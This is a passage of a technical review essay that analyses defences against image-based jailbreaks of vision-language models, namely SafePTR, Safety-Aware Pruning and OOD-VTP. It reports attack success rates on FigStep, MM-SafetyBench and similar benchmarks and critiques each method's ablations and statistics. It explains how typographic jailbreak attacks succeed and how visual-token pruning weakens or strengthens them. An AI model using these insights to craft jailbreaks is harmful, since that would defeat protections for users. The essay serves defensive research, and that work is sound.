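These figures don't fit the claim that less than 1% of tokens cause the unsafe behaviour, at least if that means four or five tokens per image. After the removal of 14 visual tokens, about three quarters of the previously successful FigStep attacks still work. The 10% setting makes more sense, since it matches the average share of tokens that the deviation threshold marked within the vulnerable layers on MM-SafetyBench.

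Even so, the threshold doesn't seem to pick out exactly the tokens that matter. Deleting 5% of tokens, about half of what the threshold marks on average, stops more than 90% of the attacks that worked. The most deviant half may cause most of the harm. Or the ranking may be imprecise, and SafePTR may succeed by deleting enough tokens to catch the important ones along with many others.

The ablation lacks a useful control, which would delete a random 5% of tokens in the same two layers, with the same safety instruction, to see whether the attacks still fail. The nearest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who deleted a random 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens. Average ASR fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%, so losing part of the image doesn't stop attacks in general, which counts in favour of SafePTR's ranking. But their test is only a partial control because it left the text intact and added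 no safety instruction.

Attack success falls most steeply in the table between 2.5% and 5% pruning. Pruning 15 more of the 576 visual tokens stops a further 176 of the 500 FigStep attacks. If harm were spread over the deviant tokens in proportion to their deviation, one would expect a more gradual decline, with the first 14 pruned tokens accounting for the largest share of it.

One possible explanation is that the text matters more than the image. SafePTR applies the same percentage to the user's question, and for a 30-token question, 2.5% is 0.75 tokens and 5% is 1.5. If the program rounds down, it deletes no text from such a question at 2.5% and one token at 5%, where the attacks stop working. This is a conjecture, since the rounding rule is unknown and longer questions would lose a token at a lower *K*.

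Results from Safety-Aware Pruning, the later method by Wang and colleagues, make it more plausible. They applied the method to a LLaVA model that was already discarding visual tokens for speed. When the method acted on visual tokens alone, it lowered the FigStep success rate from 62.2% to 47.8%. Extending it to text tokens lowered the rate to 8.2%, even though all of FigStep's harmful content is in the image. Gong and colleagues had found that the FigStep image rarely works without its accompanying instruction, which asks the model to fill in a list. Weakening a few words of that instruction could therefore be enough to stop the model from filling in the list, whatever its topic.

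Chen and colleagues never separate the deletion of image tokens from that of text tokens in their ablations. Running SafePTR on the image alone and on the text alone would show how much each contributes to the result, and how far the result depends on their maps of "harmful" image regions.

### How much the safety instruction contributes

Some of the protection may come from the safety instruction that SafePTR adds to the input. In Chen and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, AdaShield's prompt achieved about three quarters of SafePTR's reduction on each of the three benchmarks without deleting any tokens.

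The ablation has no row with the instruction but without the pruning. The 0% row, where that condition should appear, has the same four values as the undefended model, including MME to two decimal places. Adding the instruction would almost certainly have changed at least one of them.

The 2.5% row may put an upper limit on the instruction's effect. If the instruction was present there, as the method requires, the instruction and the deletion of a few tokens together lowered ASR by 11.6 points on FigStep and 8.7 points on MM-SafetyBench. The instruction alone contributed no more than that, unless deleting so few tokens makes attacks easier. These reductions are a small part of SafePTR's total of about 50 points. The FigStep reduction is also much smaller than AdaShield's 38 points, possibly because AdaShield's prompt is more elaborate and includes an instruction to examine the image first.

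The results on DeepSeek-VL2 are better evidence that SafePTR is more than a safety prompt. On FigStep, AdaShield barely changed that model's attack success rate, while SafePTR cut it from 54.4% to 0.4%. On the MM-SafetyBench images that contain only text, safety prompts made attacks more successful. The average success rate across the six scenarios was 57% without a defence, 81% with a prompt from the FigStep paper, 87% with AdaShield and about 5% with SafePTR. If SafePTR's sentence worked only as another prompt, it would have had to protect the model where two other prompts made it more vulnerable.

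However, this bound covers only the instruction acting alone, and pruning may strengthen the instruction's effect. When the model loses tokens that encourage compliance, the tokens that encourage safety receive a larger share of its attention. If so, the instruction would have little effect at 2.5% and a large effect at 5%, and the removal of harmful content would not explain the whole collapse. One could test this by computing the safety reference in advance, as Safety-Aware Pruning does, and leaving the instruction out of the input. If ASR stayed near 2%, the collapse could be attributed to pruning.

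### Why restoration makes the model safer

Chen and colleagues also ran SafePTR without its second stage, restoration, so the deleted tokens stayed out of all later layers. ASR fell to 3.8% on FigStep and 3.1% on MM-SafetyBench, nearly as low as with the full method. However, the MM-Vet score also fell from 30.3 to 24.5, and the MME score from 1503.6 to 1428.1. With restoration, the scores rose to 32.3 and 1538.1.

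The size of that drop is puzzling. LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell by almost a fifth when it lost 10% of its visual tokens, but by only about a ninth, from 36.2 to 32.1, when Wang and colleagues deleted a random 75%. Perhaps the tokens that deviate most from a safety instruction are unusually informative, such as those showing the main objects in a picture. Or the damage may come from deleting parts of the question, which the random test left intact. Permanently removing a tenth of the question's tokens can easily remove an important word. The safety instruction might also have caused some refusals, but it was presumably also present in the test with restoration, where the score was higher than the baseline.

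Restoration also made the model safer, further lowering ASR from 3.8% to 1.6% on FigStep and from 3.1% to 1.3% on MM-SafetyBench. Chen and colleagues say only that this stage retains the safety benefits. The FigStep difference is 11 answers out of 500. If the two runs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. The effect is probably real, since MM-SafetyBench has many more inputs and its ASR also fell.

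Under the most natural reading of SafePTR's merge rule, restoration brings back the deleted tokens, and attacks then succeed less often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those tokens are harmful and that keeping them out protects the model. A better explanation may be that the model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. Without the tokens for a weapon, the input is a vague picture and an odd question, which the model may try to answer. Once the weapon tokens return in the later layers, the model can identify the request, and by then the question has passed through layers 7 and 8 without committing the model to comply. If so, the protection depends on when the model processes the harmful content, and that content helps it refuse in the later layers.

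The merge rule also allows a more mundane explanation, that the deleted tokens stay out permanently while the remaining ones return with richer states. This would make the model more coherent, and it may refuse more cleanly as a result.

Reporting a refuse-to-answer rate for each stage would help to choose between these accounts, because the ASR counts both refusals and irrelevant answers as safe. If pruning alone produced many irrelevant answers and restoration turned them into refusals, the recognition account would gain considerable support. The rates would also show how much of SafePTR's measured safety comes from confused answers rather than refusals.

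### Why the defended models score higher than the undefended ones

On both tests of ordinary ability, SafePTR's scores exceed those of the undefended model for all three models.

| Model | MME: undefended | MME: AdaShield | MME: SafePTR | MM-Vet: undefended | MM-Vet: AdaShield | MM-Vet: SafePTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1503.6 | 1521.1 | 1538.1 | 30.3 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 741.6 | 474.8 | 796.1 | 18.1 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
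| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 1540.0 | 1439.7 | 1541.0 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

SafePTR reports gains on benchmarks even though it deletes part of every image, which might be expected to lower scores. Most of these gains are small enough to be measurement noise. Two points on MM-Vet amount to only about four answers. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SafePTR, measured 36.2 for the same undefended LLaVA model, which differs from SafePTR's baseline by nearly three times SafePTR's gain.

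The MME gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B comes mostly from reading text in images, where the score rose from 137.5 to 162.5, or 25 of the 34.5 points gained. This part of MME has 40 yes-or-no questions, two for each image, and awards extra points when both are answered correctly, so four changed answers can produce a 25-point rise. For MiniGPT-4, questions about whether an object is in the picture contribute 50 of the 54.5 points.

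MiniGPT-4's MME scores mean little. A model that guessed at random would get half the answers right and both answers right for a quarter of the images, which earns 75 points per topic, or 750 over the ten topics. Undefended MiniGPT-4 scored 741.6, so it had hardly any ability for a defence to damage.

Some of the improvement could still be genuine. The instruction asks the model to answer "safely and accurately", and the request for accuracy might help. The MM-Vet results in the *K* table fit this explanation, since nearly the whole gain appears at 2.5% and further pruning adds little. MME scores instead climb steadily as pruning increases to 10%, which would better fit the removal of distracting tokens. One of the speed-oriented pruning methods that Wang and colleagues tested also improved a general-ability score, raising LLaVA's result on MMBench from 64.6 to 66.9.

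DeepSeek-VL2's score on the MM-Vet questions that require reading fell from 56.7 to 49.9, even though its total score rose. The drop could be a side effect of the defence, which stops typographic attacks very thoroughly on that model. But the other two models improved slightly on these questions, and DeepSeek-VL2's text-reading score on MME did not change, so the drop may be another accident. A larger test on documents, signs and screenshots would be more informative.

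There is good evidence that restoration recovers most of the performance lost to pruning, and that 10% is a tolerable setting on these two tests. Restoration does not fully compensate at 40%, where MME falls to 1401.8 even though SafePTR restores the tokens two layers later. Chen and colleagues introduced SafePTR partly to reduce over-refusal, such as when a defence mistakes a toy water gun for a real weapon, but none of their five benchmarks consists of harmless requests that look dangerous.

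SafePTR states in its checklist that it reports error bars or similar measures of statistical significance, but its results tables contain none. In the *K* ablation, the FigStep rate of 0.1% at *K* = 80% would be half an answer out of 500, which suggests rounding or repeated runs.

### What the extra layers cost in time

SafePTR slows answers slightly. On LLaVA-1.5, it raised the average time per answer from 3.52 to 3.67 seconds, or about 4%, while Immune took 4.98 seconds and CoCA took 7.02. SafePTR added 0.03 seconds on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.25 seconds on MiniGPT-4-7B, whose answers took about ten seconds.

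The second branch adds 6% more computation, but the time this takes depends on whether the branch runs only while the model processes the prompt or also for every word of the answer. Wang and colleagues timed undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B at 94 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. They counted 8.79 trillion operations, about what one pass over an image and a short question requires, so the timing probably covers processing the prompt and little else. If so, two extra layers would add about 6 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues used slower RTX 3090 cards, but the difference in speed is too small to explain an increase from 6 milliseconds to 150.

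If both branches also ran for every word of the answer, the total would rise by up to 0.22 seconds, to 3.74. The measured time lies between the two predictions, so we can't tell from it how the program handles the answer. Other factors can change the time by a similar amount. AdaShield only lengthens the prompt, yet it adds 0.10 seconds on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.36 on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. A defence that changes the length of the answers also changes the average time. Measuring the time taken to process the prompt separately from the time taken to generate a fixed number of words would avoid this problem.

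### The limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledge

Chen and colleagues name two limitations. SafePTR needs the model's hidden states, and its user must first search for the model's vulnerable layers. Outsiders cannot access the hidden states of a closed model such as GPT-4, so only the company that runs it could use the method.

The other limitation is that *K* stays fixed regardless of how risky an input is. The 10% setting also comes from tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Chen and colleagues used it unchanged on two other models in which the threshold had marked different shares of tokens.

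In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues criticise how SafePTR chooses tokens but leave it out of their main comparisons, which compare their own method, Safety-Aware Pruning, with speed-oriented pruning methods and an external safety filter. Their method also selects a fixed number of suspect visual tokens, ten per image, whether or not the image is harmful.

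## When pruning for speed weakens safety: Safety-Aware Pruning

Developers who prune visual tokens for speed usually check that the model can still answer ordinary questions, but Wang and colleagues found that this pruning can also make jailbreaks easier. Their remedy, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), presented at ICML 2026, keeps the existing pruning method but restores a few of the discarded tokens and shifts attention towards them.

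### What speed-oriented pruning does to attack success

Wang and colleagues compared eight published methods with the unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B. Six delete 75% of the visual tokens, leaving 144 of 576. The other two, LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, condense the image into a few learned vectors. The table also includes their random control, mentioned earlier. The attack success rate (ASR) averages results on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV. The ability score averages results on MMBench, MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA, which test ordinary use.

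| Method | What decides which tokens stay | Visual tokens left | ASR (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 576 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random | Chance | 144 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| TRIM | Relevance to the question | 144 | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| FitPrune | Relevance to the question | 144 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| SparseVLM | Relevance to the question | 144 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| HiPrune | Importance within the image | 144 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
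| PruMerge | Importance within the image | 144 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | Importance within the image | 144 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | Learned compression | 4 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Learned compression | 1 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

The random control removes as many tokens as the six methods do, but ASR stays level, so the choice of tokens must matter more than their number. The six methods raise average ASR by 6 to 9 points, while ability falls by at most 3.4. Wang and colleagues give separate benchmark results for five of them, and ASR rises in all 15 comparisons. Some of these rises are small, and the test sets are small too. The printed rates are consistent with 504 inputs from MM-SafetyBench and 280 from JailBreakV, so HiPrune's increase of 1.8 points on JailBreakV comes to about five answers.

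Wang and colleagues conclude that selecting tokens by relevance to the question does the most damage on average. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the two groups differ by about one point and FasterVLM, which does not use the question, has the highest rate.

Part of TRIM's higher ASR may come from retraining the model rather than from pruning. TRIM ranks visual tokens by how well they match the question in CLIP's representation. *Less is More* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TRIM, reports an MMBench score of 64.4 when TRIM is added to a finished model and 67.4 when the model is also retrained with it. Wang and colleagues report 66.9 for TRIM, compared with 64.6 for the unpruned model, which suggests that they used the retrained version. The other four methods with separate MMBench scores all score below the unpruned model, so they don't raise the same doubt.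 But the doubt affects most of the later experiments, because Wang and colleagues ran nearly all their ablations on TRIM.

LLaVA-Mini's low ASR is harder to interpret because the model was trained separately. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Mini*, added four layers in which the question's tokens absorb information from all 576 visual tokens, followed by a module that condenses the image into one vector. They trained these parts together with the language model, and this training may have made LLaVA-Mini refuse more often than LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-Mini is both faster and safer than LLaVA-1.5, but it is unclear whether the compression makes it safer.

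The harm from speed-oriented pruning may also depend on the model or the method. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested four other speed-oriented methods on LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen-2.5-VL. Across the eight combinations of method and model, the change in the average share of harmless answers ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6. One method, FastV, barely changed Qwen-2.5-VL's average of 40%, but the share fell from 20% to 4% on FigStep's images and rose from 61% to 73% on HADES, another collection of image attacks. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also interpret the research so far as showing that compression can raise or lower robustness, depending on which visual evidence survives.

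### Why losing the background might matter

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher ASR to a shift in attention. Fast pruning methods mostly discard background tokens and keep the main objects, which often carry the harmful meaning in an attack image. The attention that the background used to receive then moves to those objects. They call this "Pruning-Induced Malicious Amplification".

To express it as a formula, they divide the visual tokens into a harmful set *M* and a benign set *B*. For a token with query *q*, the harmful share of its visual attention is

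$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad S = \sum_{j\in M}\exp(q\cdot k_j), \qquad N = \sum_{m\in B}\exp(q\cdot k_m)$$

Suppose the harmful tokens contribute *S* = 30 and the background *N* = 90. The harmful share is 30/120, or 25%. If a fast method keeps every harmful token but cuts the background's contribution to 10, the share rises to 30/40, or 75%. Randomly deleting three quarters of the tokens shrinks both sums by about the same proportion, to about 7.5 and 22.5, so the share stays at about 25%.

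The formula leaves out text tokens, which Wang and colleagues argue would only add terms to the denominator without changing the conclusion. Including them would not reverse the effect, but it could make it much smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that over 80% of attention in the deeper layers of LLaVA models goes to the instruction's tokens. If text contributes 480 in the example, the harmful tokens' share of all attention rises only from 5% to 5.8%. The image receives more attention in the early layers, so the effect could be larger there.

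### How well the evidence fits

Wang and colleagues measure concentration by the entropy of the attention weights among the visual tokens, after rescaling those weights to add up to one:

$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

The quantity *e<sup>H</sup>* roughly measures how many tokens share the attention. The unpruned model has an entropy of 3.39, equivalent to an even spread over about 30 tokens. TRIM has 2.31, or about 10 tokens, and random pruning has 3.20, or about 25. All six fast methods have lower entropy and higher ASR than the unpruned model and random pruning.

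Among the six methods, entropy and ASR are only weakly related. FasterVLM has the second-highest entropy but also the highest ASR. LLaVA-Mini fits even less well. It has the lowest ASR, but its language model receives one visual token, which gives an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, by Wang and colleagues' formula. They list no entropy for LLaVA-Mini, but they show an attention map for it that covers the whole image. The map presumably shows the compression step, which involves a different kind of attention.

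Random pruning also lowered entropy by only 0.19, although keeping a random quarter of many similar tokens should lower it by about ln 4, or 1.39. This is probably because a few tokens hold much of the attention in the unpruned model and random deletion often removes them. These tokens could be harmful objects or attention sinks. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) warns that attention in the image encoder can overrate outlier tokens that carry little information. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (2025) corrects attention scores that favour recent positions and padding. Attention-based pruning therefore does not keep only foreground tokens.

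Wang and colleagues tested the effect of attention by changing it directly, which gives better evidence than comparing methods. They ran TRIM and divided the image tokens' attention scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. A higher τ flattens the distribution without changing which tokens are present. As τ fell from 1.9 to 1.0, entropy dropped from 2.8 to 2.3 and ASR on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%, which supports a causal role for attention.

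The paper describes ability as relatively stable, but ScienceQA accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%. Setting τ = 1.0 gives ordinary TRIM, which scores 69.5% on ScienceQA, so the lower accuracy must have occurred at higher temperatures. Flattening attention thus lowered ASR by 7 points but also reduced accuracy, possibly by as much as 9 points. The model may have become safer partly because it understood the images less well. Dividing the scores before the softmax can also change how much attention goes to the text, which might have contributed.

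The formula also implies that random pruning should leave ASR unchanged. As predicted, ASR on MM-SafetyBench changed little at first, from 59.4% without pruning to 60.1% with half the tokens pruned and 58.3% with 70% pruned. It then fell to 55.6% at 80% and 34.9% at 99%, when about six visual tokens remained. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall at extreme ratios to lost information.

The last piece of evidence, from removing image regions, is weak. Removing the foreground lowered ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%. Removing the background raised ASR to 65.87%, with a ScienceQA score of 69.46, and both figures are identical to TRIM's in the main results. The "background removed" condition therefore seems to be the same as TRIM. If so, it repeats the original observation and cannot confirm the explanation for it. The foreground result is new, but it came with a four-point loss on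 ScienceQA, and half the attacks still worked.

Together, the random control and the temperature test make it likely that concentrated attention contributes to the problem, but they don't establish that the attention is concentrated on harmful content specifically.

### How Safety-Aware Pruning works

SAP runs after the fast method has chosen its tokens, and has three steps. It first looks for "malicious anchors", the retained visual tokens that seem most responsible for a jailbreak. Write *A*[*t*, *v<sub>i</sub>*] for the attention from text token *t* to visual token *v<sub>i</sub>*, and *P* for the set of instruction tokens. The score is

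$$\text{score}(v_i) = \left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P} A[t,v_i]\right]\cdot\big(1-\cos(v_i, v_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

The second factor is SafePTR's deviation score, except that SAP gets the reference *v*<sub>safe</sub> by running a safety instruction through the model once, in advance. SAP marks the ten highest-scoring tokens.

SAP then replaces the 10% of retained tokens that the fast method ranked lowest, about 14 of 144, with randomly chosen discarded tokens. The sequence stays the same length, so the model stays fast. SAP doesn't check whether the restored tokens are benign, although SafePTR marked some background tokens as harmful in its example.

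In the last step, SAP multiplies the attention to each anchor by 0.4 and divides the remaining 60% equally among the returned tokens. With λ = 0.6 and *R* for the set of returned tokens, the new weights are

$$\hat A[v_i] = (1-\lambda)A[v_i]\ \text{ for anchors}, \qquad \hat A[v_i] = A[v_i] + \frac{\lambda\sum_{j\in\text{anchors}}A[v_j]}{|R|}\ \text{ for } i \in R$$

SAP repeats this in every attention head of every layer, for each word of the answer. In the earlier example, pruning raised the harmful share of visual attention to 75%. If the ten anchors are exactly the harmful tokens, SAP lowers that share to 30%, close to the original 25%. Each returned token gains about 0.03 in attention weight, more than four times the average for a visual token. A considerable amount of the model's attention therefore goes to image patches that SAP picked at random.

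Calling the anchors "malicious" may be an overstatement. Harmless images also get ten of them, and the ranking may depend mostly on attention. Attention weights can differ between tokens by a factor of a hundred, whereas the deviation probably varies much less. Wang and colleagues did not test ranking by attention alone. They replaced the safety instruction with three others, such as one about compliance with safety standards, and ASR changed by at most 3 points. They conclude that any safety instruction leads to the same "safe" region in the model, but ASR would also change little if the deviation hardly affected the ranking. Testing an instruction unrelated to safety would help distinguish between these explanations.

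### What the entropy bound proves

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for SAP. They treat its effect as a mixture of two attention distributions, one from the pruned model and one over the returned tokens. Because entropy is concave, the mixture satisfies

$$H(A_{\text{SAP}}) \ge (1-\lambda)H(A_{\text{pruned}}) + \lambda H(A_{\text{returned}})$$

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't always guarantee that entropy rises. Fourteen returned tokens have an entropy of at most ln 14, or 2.64. HiPrune's entropy without SAP is 2.79, so with λ = 0.6 the bound is at most 2.70, which is lower.

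Higher entropy does not by itself make a model safe. Entropy measures how widely attention spreads, regardless of what the tokens mean. An even split between two weapon tokens has the same entropy as an even split between two patches of sky. Wang and colleagues connect entropy to safety by arguing that concentrated attention moves the pruned model's output away from the original model's, but they state this as a trend without deriving it. Even if the trend holds, staying close to the original model would be a poor guarantee of safety, because the original LLaVA-1.5-7B gives harmful answers to 54% of the attacks.

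### Results when SAP acts on the image

The main tests apply SAP to visual tokens only. The table gives averages over the same benchmarks as before. On these, the unpruned model averages an ASR of 54.0% and an ability score of 64.5%.

| Fast method | ASR without SAP (%) | ASR with SAP (%) | Ability without SAP (%) | Ability with SAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
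| HiPrune | 59.8 | 48.6 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| PruMerge | 61.9 | 44.8 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2 | 47.6 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1 | 48.6 | 64.3 | 62.9 |

SAP more than reverses the harm from pruning in all five cases, leaving the attack success rate 4 to 9 points below the unpruned model's. It is still a weak defence against jailbreaks, because 45% to 50% of the attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues repeated the TRIM test with five random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. SAP's random choices therefore have little effect on the results, but these deviations don't include the uncertainty from having only about 500 questions per benchmark, which is about 2 points.

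In the random control, deleting 75% of tokens at random with no defence gave an ASR of 52.7% and an ability score of 63.0%. TRIM with SAP gave 50.2% and 63.5%, so random pruning achieves nearly the same balance and is much simpler. HiPrune and FasterVLM with SAP do better than random pruning on both measures, so the case for SAP is stronger with those two methods.

The ablation on TRIM separates the returned tokens from the shift in attention.

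| Version | MM-SafetyBench ASR (%) | FigStep ASR (%) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM alone | 65.9 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Returned tokens only | 63.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| Attention shift only | 53.6 | 50.4 | 63.2 |
| Both | 52.8 | 47.8 | 67.3 |

Most of the safety gain comes from weakening the ten anchors. Returning background tokens adds little to safety, even though, in theory, losing the background causes the problem. Fourteen tokens may be too few to rebuild it. The returned tokens mainly help ability, since the attention shift alone lowers the MMBench score by almost four points and combining it with the returned tokens recovers the loss. The equations define the shift only when returned tokens can receive the attention, so it is unclear where the attention went in the version without them.

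Using more anchors makes the model safer but less capable. With 30 anchors instead of 10, ASR fell to 47.4% on MM-SafetyBench and 42.8% on FigStep, but the MMBench score also fell, from 67.3 to 59.0. The lower MMBench score suggests that high-scoring tokens also matter for ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues chose 10 anchors based partly on the same benchmarks they use to report their results.

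In another test, SAP shifted attention in only half of the layers. On MM-SafetyBench, ASR was 60.7% when SAP acted in the first 16 layers, 56.2% in the last 16 and 52.8% in all 32. SafePTR's sliding-window test, which removed the whole image from a few layers, had found much less benefit from acting in later layers. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but SAP's result is a reason not to assume the later layers are harmless.

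At pruning ratios from 50% to 90%, TRIM with SAP kept ASR on MM-SafetyBench between 50.4% and 52.8%. Wang and colleagues report only one baseline ASR for TRIM without SAP, so SAP's contribution at the other ratios is unknown. Random pruning without SAP had an ASR of 52.2% at the 90% ratio.

The stable ability scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated questions that the unpruned model answers correctly, using ten random selections of visual tokens. On MMBench, more than 80% of these questions stayed correct with at least eight of the ten selections. They also found that pruning LLaVA-1.5 turns some wrong answers into right ones, which offsets half to two thirds of the losses in average accuracy. An average can therefore stay flat while many answers change and visual detail disappears. The four ability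 tests also don't measure over-refusal.

SAP adds little to the measured time. An answer took 94.3 milliseconds without pruning, 55.9 with TRIM, and 57.2 with TRIM and SAP. These times probably cover little more than processing the prompt. Because SAP adjusts attention again for every new word, timing a long answer would better show how much time it adds.

### Comparison with LlavaGuard

Wang and colleagues also compared SAP with LlavaGuard, an external model that screens images. On TRIM, the two gave similar protection, but LlavaGuard nearly tripled the time per answer.

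| Defence added to TRIM | MM-SafetyBench ASR (%) | FigStep ASR (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| LlavaGuard | 51.6 | 49.4 | 160.1 |
| SAP | 52.8 | 47.8 | 57.2 |
| Both | 41.1 | 35.8 | 162.4 |

LlavaGuard is not the most demanding baseline, and LlamaGuard-3-Vision would have been a more natural comparison. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, trained their model to rate images against a written content policy and demonstrated it on image datasets and the output of image generators. A jailbreak often combines an image with a question that makes it dangerous, and Helff and colleagues describe LlamaGuard-3-Vision as a filter that focuses on conversations.

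On MM-SafetyBench, about 80% of TRIM's successful attacks still succeeded under SAP, and about 78% under LlavaGuard. If the two defences stopped attacks independently, about 63% would succeed against both together, for an ASR of 41.3%. The measured ASR was 41.1%, so the defences seem to catch largely different attacks. This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion to use both when time allows.

### Where the 62% comes from

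Wang and colleagues say in the abstract that SAP reduces ASR "by up to 62%" without compromising efficiency or utility. The figure comes from a second version of SAP that also acts on text tokens. With FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench, this version cut ASR from 72.0% to 10.3%, a fall of 62 percentage points, or 86% in relative terms. The largest fall for the image-only version is 25 points, with PruMerge on FigStep.

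| Fast method and benchmark | Without SAP (%) | SAP on image (%) | SAP on image and text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM, MM-SafetyBench | 65.9 | 52.8 | 20.0 |
| TRIM, FigStep | 62.2 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| TRIM, JailBreakV | 58.9 | 50.0 | 15.4 |
| FasterVLM, MM-SafetyBench | 72.0 | 54.6 | 10.3 |
| FasterVLM, FigStep | 63.0 | 41.8 | 12.6 |
| FasterVLM, JailBreakV | 54.6 | 46.4 | 18.6 |

These results are much better on all three benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues report no ability scores or timings for the version that produced them. Their evidence that SAP preserves ability and speed comes entirely from the image-only version, so the abstract combines safety results from one version with ability and speed results from the other.

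The missing scores matter because the text contains the user's question. If SAP marks ten text tokens, as it does for images, it weakens a third of a 30-token question. Part of the low ASR could therefore come from confused answers, as with SafePTR. The description also doesn't make clear which text tokens would receive the attention, since the fast methods discard only visual tokens.

For MM-SafetyBench, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refusal, so Wang and colleagues could have reported how often the model refused, but they published only the ASR. Refusal rates on the attacks, along with MMBench and MM-Vet scores for the text version, would show whether that version makes the model refuse or just prevents it from understanding the request.

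## Removing the visual tokens that fit the text least: OOD-VTP

Wang and colleagues found that attention-guided pruning raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 54% to as much as 63%, while random pruning did not raise it. But in July 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that deleting the least-attended visual tokens can make a model refuse more often if the deletion happens at the right layer. They presented their method, out-of-distribution visual token pruning (OOD-VTP), at ACM Multimedia 2026. Unlike SafePTR, OOD-VTP does not use a safety instruction as a reference point, leaves the text unchanged and does not restore the tokens it removes.

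### Visual tokens as unfamiliar input

An input is out of distribution when it differs from a model's training data, and models often behave unpredictably on such inputs. Gu and colleagues hypothesise that images are out of distribution for a language model because training never aligns vision and language perfectly, so some visual tokens match the model's representations badly. These tokens disturb the model's internal state, which makes it more likely to give harmful answers and to hallucinate, or make false statements about the image.

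Some earlier evidence supports this. In *ETA* (2024), replacing visual embeddings with their nearest text embeddings reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 7%. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* reports a correlation of 0.78 between a model's image–text gap after its first training stage and its later unsafe rate. But the first result comes from changing all of an image's tokens, and the second from comparing whole models. OOD-VTP relies on a narrower assumption, that a subset of the tokens in each image causes the harm and can be identified.

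### A distance made of attention

Write *A*(*t*, *v*) for the attention from text token *t* to visual token *v*, averaged over the attention heads of a layer, and *S* for the last half of the text tokens. The distance between *v* and the text is

$$D(v) = \min_{t\in S}\big(-A(t,v)\big) = -\max_{t\in S} A(t,v)$$

A visual token is far from the text when no token in the second half of the text attends to it much. OOD-VTP deletes a fixed share of the visual tokens, starting with the farthest. Gu and colleagues use the second half because later tokens have had more chance to gather information from the image and the question, and because using half worked best in their tests.

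As an example with invented numbers, suppose an image has four visual tokens, the second half of the question has two tokens, and OOD-VTP deletes half of the visual tokens.

| Visual token | Attention from first text token | Attention from second text token | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | deleted |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | deleted |
| Hand | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.08 | kept |
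| Pistol | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 | kept |

OOD-VTP keeps the hand because one text token attends to it, even though the other does not. If the distance used the average instead of the minimum, OOD-VTP would remove the hand and keep the wall. Gu and colleagues tried the minimum, average and maximum, and the minimum gave the best results.

The rule also keeps the pistol if the user asks about it, because the text then attends to it. This looks like a weakness in a defence. On FigStep's images, the rule can remove the harmful writing, because the accompanying question mentions only a numbered list with empty items. In the examples Gu and colleagues print, deleting 25% of the tokens left much of the harmful writing in place, and the model complied. Deleting 75% removed far more of it, and the model refused.

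### Searching for the layer

Gu and colleagues chose the layer and the share by testing different settings on a held-out part of each benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they tried all 28 layers with shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, or 84 settings per benchmark. HADES, one of the three attack collections, has 750 image–text pairs that combine harmful writing, a generated picture and an optimised image.

| Benchmark | Layers where pruning worked well | Chosen layer | Share deleted |
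|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 13 to 17 | 13 | 75% |
| HADES | 1 to 12 | 2 | 75% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 9 to 12 | 11 | 50% |

They call these the robust-pruning layers. Their explanation is that the average distance is lowest there, as the text tokens absorb the visual information that matches them, and rises again in deeper layers. That would be a property of the model, so the same layers should work against every attack, but the range for FigStep does not overlap with either of the others. In LLaVA-OneVision, the second model they tested, the search picked layers 3 to 5 for the three attack collections.

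### Refusals and harmless answers

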